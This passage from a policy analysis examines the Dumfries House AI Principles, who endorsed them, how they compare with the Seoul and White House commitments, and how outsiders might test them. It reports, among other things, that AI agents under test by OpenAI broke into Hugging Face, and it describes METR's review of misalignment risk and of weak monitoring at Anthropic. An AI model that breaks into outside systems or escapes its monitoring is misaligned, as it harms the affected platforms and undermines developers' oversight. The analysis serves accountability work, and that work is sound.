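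The table gives the strongest description that the evidence supports for each organisation. A "participant" took part in the talks, and an "endorser" has publicly welcomed or supported the result.

| Organisation | Who represented it | What it said about the Principles | Strongest supported description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sarah Friar in September; George Osborne gave the December statement | "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles" | Participant and endorser |
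| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, in September and December | An "important initiative" | Participant and endorser, through its chair |
| Anthropic | Unnamed people, in September and December | No statement from Ditchley or Reuters | Participant |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang in September; unnamed people in December | No statement from Ditchley or Reuters | Participant |
| Microsoft | Unnamed people | No statement from Ditchley or Reuters | Participant |
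| Amazon | Unnamed people | No statement from Ditchley or Reuters | Participant |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Sir John Lazar gave the statement | "A welcome contribution" | Endorser |
| The King's Foundation | Its headquarters hosted the September meeting | "Welcomes the publication" | Endorser, closely tied to the convener |
| British government | Kanishka Narayan in September; Andy Burnham in December | No reported comment on the text | Attended both events |

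### The four companies without a quoted statement

Ditchley's announcement includes no comment from Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, and Reuters quotes nobody from these companies about the Principles. This is weak evidence of their views, because such announcements usually include only two or three outside comments, and Ditchley may have asked only Osborne and Lazar. Any of the four companies could also have welcomed the Principles on its own website or through an executive's post, which would be enough to count it as an endorser.

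Comments from Nvidia and Anthropic would have been the most useful, because Huang and Amodei had disagreed in public about a slowdown. If both companies had explained what they thought "prudence at the frontier" required, readers could have seen whether the talks had brought them closer to agreement. Their presence at the palace shows only that both were willing to be associated with the result.

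In the same week, Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, made a separate proposal in an open letter to the US Congress, asking for immediate legislation and a standalone AI regulator. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible but that with AI "my feelings are different". Nothing suggests that he wrote the letter for Microsoft, though his position is easy to confuse with the company's. LaCasse covers the letter and the Principles in the same article.

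The lists of companies also vary between reports. The Associated Press named four companies at the palace and left out Microsoft and Amazon, while LaCasse's list of signatories includes Microsoft but not Amazon. LaCasse wrote "such as" before the names and Reuters ended its own list with "and others", so neither list was meant to be complete, and Amazon's absence from some reports doesn't show that it held back. Ditchley's list is the most reliable because Ditchley knew whom it had worked with.

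### Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese laboratories

Even Ditchley's list does not name large developers such as Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, or any Chinese laboratory. But Ditchley also referred to "other major technology companies", which could include one or more of them.

If a company was not among the endorsers, Ditchley may not have invited it, or it may have declined because it was busy or objected to the project. It may also have joined the talks but preferred not to appear in the announcement. A Chinese laboratory might have had to consider how its government would regard a British royal initiative with many American firms, though Chinese scientists attended the 2023 dialogue at Ditchley Park.

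Meta, Mistral and several Chinese laboratories have released models that anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model only through its own service can restrict it or switch it off after discovering a danger. A developer can't take back a model once thousands of people have copies, so it has to exercise prudence before the release. Had companies that release downloadable models been involved, they might have wanted the second principle to distinguish between the two kinds of release, or might have resisted any wording that did.

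## How to judge whether the principles are kept

Nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep the Principles. The Ditchley Foundation announced no deadlines, reporting duties or monitor when it published them, and D'Cruz mentions no follow-up in the notice for The King's Foundation. Faisal says the full five-page document creates no enforcement mechanism, and Thesis9 adds that it carries no penalties. A company that ignored all ten principles would risk some embarrassment if people found out.

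Arroyo's one promise about the future was that Ditchley would work with "a range of partners" and continue to "support international efforts to develop AI that serves humanity and our environment". That describes the charity's general work on AI, which it would presumably have continued anyway. He did not mention a progress report, another meeting or a revised edition.

Ditchley is too small a charity to audit a company like Nvidia, but each December it could write to the six companies it named, ask what each had changed because of the Principles, and publish the replies. However, Ditchley depends on people accepting its invitations, and they may be less keen to return if it publicly assesses their work. A university or the Royal Academy of Engineering might be a better choice.

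### Whether voluntary pledges are enough

Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists who convened the 2023 dialogue at Ditchley Park, heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Thesis9 reports that he welcomed the Principles but had a serious reservation. He told the BBC that recent cyberattacks, and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption protecting online data, show that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He also complained that governments had been courting AI companies with incentives while the companies warned about their own products. Part of his objection is therefore to governments' conduct, which Ditchley could not resolve by improving the wording of the Principles.

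The general argument against voluntary pledges is that companies are most likely to break them when they matter most. A company can easily keep a promise to be careful when it faces little competition. If a rival is about to release a better model, the company may lose customers by keeping the promise, while breaking it would bring a few bad headlines. A law can increase the penalty for a breach and bind the rival too. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made a similar argument about American pledges in September. He said the risks could be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

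Hassabis in effect replies that shared values can guide choices that regulation doesn't reach. There are many such choices. Faisal reports that the Principles call for protecting the entry-level jobs in which young people start their careers. It is hard to imagine a sensible law telling a bank how many graduates to hire, but the bank's managers could still consider the principle when deciding whether to replace trainees with software.

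A chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) warns in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that early rules based on speculative harms can entrench mistaken assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risks. The engineer would rather invest in the technical capacity to see what is happening and intervene quickly. But this is hardly a defence of the Principles as they stand, because someone would still have to do the monitoring and would need enough access to do it.

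The reply that appeals to values works well for the trainees but badly for the dangers that worry Russell. A government could require tests before a company releases a model that might help people break into computer systems, so there is little reason to rely on the company's values alone.

Governments might also treat pledges as a reason to delay legislation. So far there is no sign that the Principles have had this effect in Britain. Two days before the launch, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government already planned to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

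A public promise can occasionally have some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be doing that. But the promise has to be specific enough to be false, and a statement like "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles" probably isn't.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

AI companies had already made more specific promises than these. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, including Nvidia. All six companies that Ditchley named in 2026 are among the twenty.

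Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain when the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. If the company could not keep the risks below that threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. This is a much more demanding commitment than agreeing that prudence is common sense.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind, including all six of Ditchley's named contributors. xAI, also on the list, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published the finished version in August.

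Most of the signatories kept the part of the promise that was easiest to check. It is much harder to know whether they would stop work on a dangerous model, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. If a framework has never stopped a release, the models may have been safe or the threshold may have been too high.

Time magazine reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without details of its safety testing. Google said it was fulfilling them. Because Google was a named signatory and its promise was fairly definite, the parliamentarians could quote the text and Google felt it had to respond, but nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

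Outsiders also have trouble finding the evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises from 2023. The average was a little over half the available marks. On protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, it was 17%. Some low-scoring companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, and a score based on disclosure can't distinguish them from companies with poor security.

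### The White House deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed commitments at the White House twelve days after the meeting at Dumfries House. Duball calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four of the six companies also had people in Ditchley's talks. Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the Principles but did not sign the White House document.

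The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend). They also agreed to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent committee of the board review progress. Huang had told the King's guests that safety was each company's responsibility, but now said that developers were "moving together as one".

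The document set no deadlines at first. The White House published some on 3 December, the day before the Buckingham Palace launch (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

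These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. A company can hire an auditor on December 31, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company that aims to hold a meeting in January but fails to do so has arguably still kept its word. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems right, since the administration announced no means of enforcement and Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

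Opinions of the accord partly depend on what one compares it with. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Compared with a law it is weak. Compared with the Principles it gives an outsider a good deal to work with:

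| | Dumfries House Principles | Seoul commitments | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | None published | Twenty companies | Six companies |
| A specific demand | A route of appeal to a human in highly consequential decisions | Don't deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | Hire an external auditor |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for publishing a framework | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
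| Who checks | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed, though anyone can read the frameworks | External auditors and board committees |
| Penalty | None | None | None announced |

The empty cells for the Principles are at least consistent with how the Palace saw them. According to an AI Weekly report cited by KBY Technologies, no company formally signed the Principles, and royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support".

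None of the three texts sets a penalty, so the practical difference is whether anyone can show that a company has broken its commitment. A journalist can ask Nvidia for the name of its auditor on 1 January, but there is no set date for checking whether Nvidia has been prudent, and no clear yes-or-no answer to expect.

The Principles cover a wider range of subjects than the Seoul and White House commitments, which concentrate on the safety of powerful models. A company could meet every one of those commitments while ignoring schools, jobs and the neighbours of its data centres. That is a good reason to find a way to test the Principles instead of dismissing them.

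### How to test a principle

Anyone can turn one of the principles into a test in four steps:

1. Rewrite it as a duty whose performance an outsider could observe.
2. Name the person or organisation that owes the duty.
3. Decide what evidence would count as a pass or a failure, before looking at any.
4. Set a date for checking.

Faisal reports that under the Principles, a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. Suppose a parole board uses an AI system that recommends which prisoners to release. The board's duty could be to have a member read each prisoner's file and record reasons before refusing release. An inspector could check a year later whether the board had done this.

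The choice of evidence needs the most thought. The inspector would do better to compare the members' decisions with the system's recommendations than to look only for a signature on each refusal, a test the board will pass easily. If the members followed the system in all of 500 cases, the system may be very accurate, but more likely the members aren't really deciding. The inspector could then show them some files without the recommendation and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

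The Principles are least helpful for the second step, because none of the headlines identifies who has to act. Whoever designs the test has to choose who that is, and a company can fairly object that it never agreed to the duty it is being tested on. A critic could also write a test that no company would pass. One remedy is to send the test to the company in advance and ask whether it accepts the terms. A refusal would be informative, particularly if the company explained which duty it would accept instead.

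Sir John Lazar's list from the launch helps with the first step because engineers already know how to observe most of what he asked for. To check accountability, a tester can ask for the name of the person who approved a release. To check testing, the tester can ask which tests the developers ran and whether anyone outside the company saw the results. To check monitoring, the tester can ask what the company has looked for since the release and what it found.

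Lazar's last item was the ability to intervene when things go wrong. A company can claim this ability for years without discovering that it lacks it. The best evidence would be when the company last practised shutting the system down, as in a fire drill, and how many minutes it took.

KBY Technologies proposes a quicker test, watching whether companies begin to cite the Principles in their terms or safety reports. But a company can easily quote "human accountability", and may attach the phrase to something it was already doing. KBY Technologies also looks for a company that changes a product or policy and gives the Principles as its reason, which is stronger evidence.

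### Testing "prudence at the frontier"

The principle on prudence is one of the hardest to test, because a reckless company and a careful one may both go years without an accident. A reasonable version of the duty would require a company to publish its reasons for believing that a powerful model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and to let independent experts examine them, including the evidence it keeps private. This duty would apply to every developer of frontier models, but Nvidia, whose main business is chips, would need a different one for its sales. The evidence would be the company's report and the experts' review, both due before each major release.

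METR carried out a check much like this about six weeks before the launch. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

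Whether Anthropic was prudent depends on what the word covers. The level of risk in July was acceptable, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving outsiders something to review. It does much less well on Lazar's criteria of testing and monitoring, which it will need more as its models improve. A car with doubtful brakes is fairly safe at walking pace, but its driver would be imprudent to speed up without checking them. The ability to intervene, which Lazar also includes, would need a separate test, such as the shutdown drill.

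The obvious time for a second check is when Anthropic publishes its next risk report. To pass, the company would have to persuade METR, or a reviewer with similar access, that its methods would now detect a rise in risk. A reviewer could conclude this without knowing whether the risk had risen, so the check would test prudence better than waiting for an accident.

The report and the review both came before 4 December, so they can't show whether Anthropic kept the Principles. They give a baseline, but any later improvement in practice could be partly credited to the Principles only if it was connected with them. The comparison is also unfair to Anthropic if other companies publish less, because a company that discloses nothing gives METR nothing to criticise. A fair test would have to count a missing report as a failure.

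Even a good outside review can miss what a company's own staff know. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier. Someone relying on OpenAI's published statements that spring would probably not have learned of those concerns. A stricter version of the test would include whether employees can speak to the reviewers without their managers present.

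### The G20 plan

Only governments can add the penalties that the Principles lack, and Burnham's plan for a global agreement on AI might lead them to do so. Five days after the September meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham wanted Britain to act as an honest broker for the agreement. He hopes leaders will ratify it at the Manchester summit in November 2027, when Britain's presidency ends.

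Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had just written to him. It warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

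The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These are close to what Lazar wanted from engineers, and much closer to testable duties than any of the ten headlines in the Principles. The Compact's central idea, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans always retain control over AI systems. This is stronger than the corresponding headline in the Principles, which calls for accountability where the stakes are ultimate.

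For the Principles to become law by this route, others would have to add to them. British officials might start with "prudence at the frontier" and propose a clause requiring developers to submit their most capable models to independent checks before release. The other G20 governments would then have to accept that clause, but it still would not bind companies, because G20 declarations are political agreements. Each country would have to pass a law that defined which models it covered, appointed a regulator and set a fine. Very little of Ditchley's wording might be left by then.

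There is little evidence that Burnham's plan draws on the Principles. He announced it before Ditchley published them, and Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him about AI at the committee, writes that a parliamentary report from a fortnight earlier had set out many of the principles that Burnham took up. Ditchley's text could still strengthen Burnham's case because companies were involved in it. He could tell a reluctant government that people from Nvidia and OpenAI had helped to write a text calling for prudence, so the idea can't be entirely hostile to business.

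The United States is likely to be the most important reluctant government. The G20 works by consensus, all six companies that Ditchley named are American or American-owned, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation. He might accept a voluntary compact that resembled his own accord, which already includes outside evaluation. The Manchester summit would then produce another set of pledges, but these would have government backing and perhaps clearer duties.

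According to a Politico report cited by Thesis9, Burnham thinks waiting until November 2027 would be too slow. Yet his government has put the international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, though MPs have pressed for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither the agreement nor the law.
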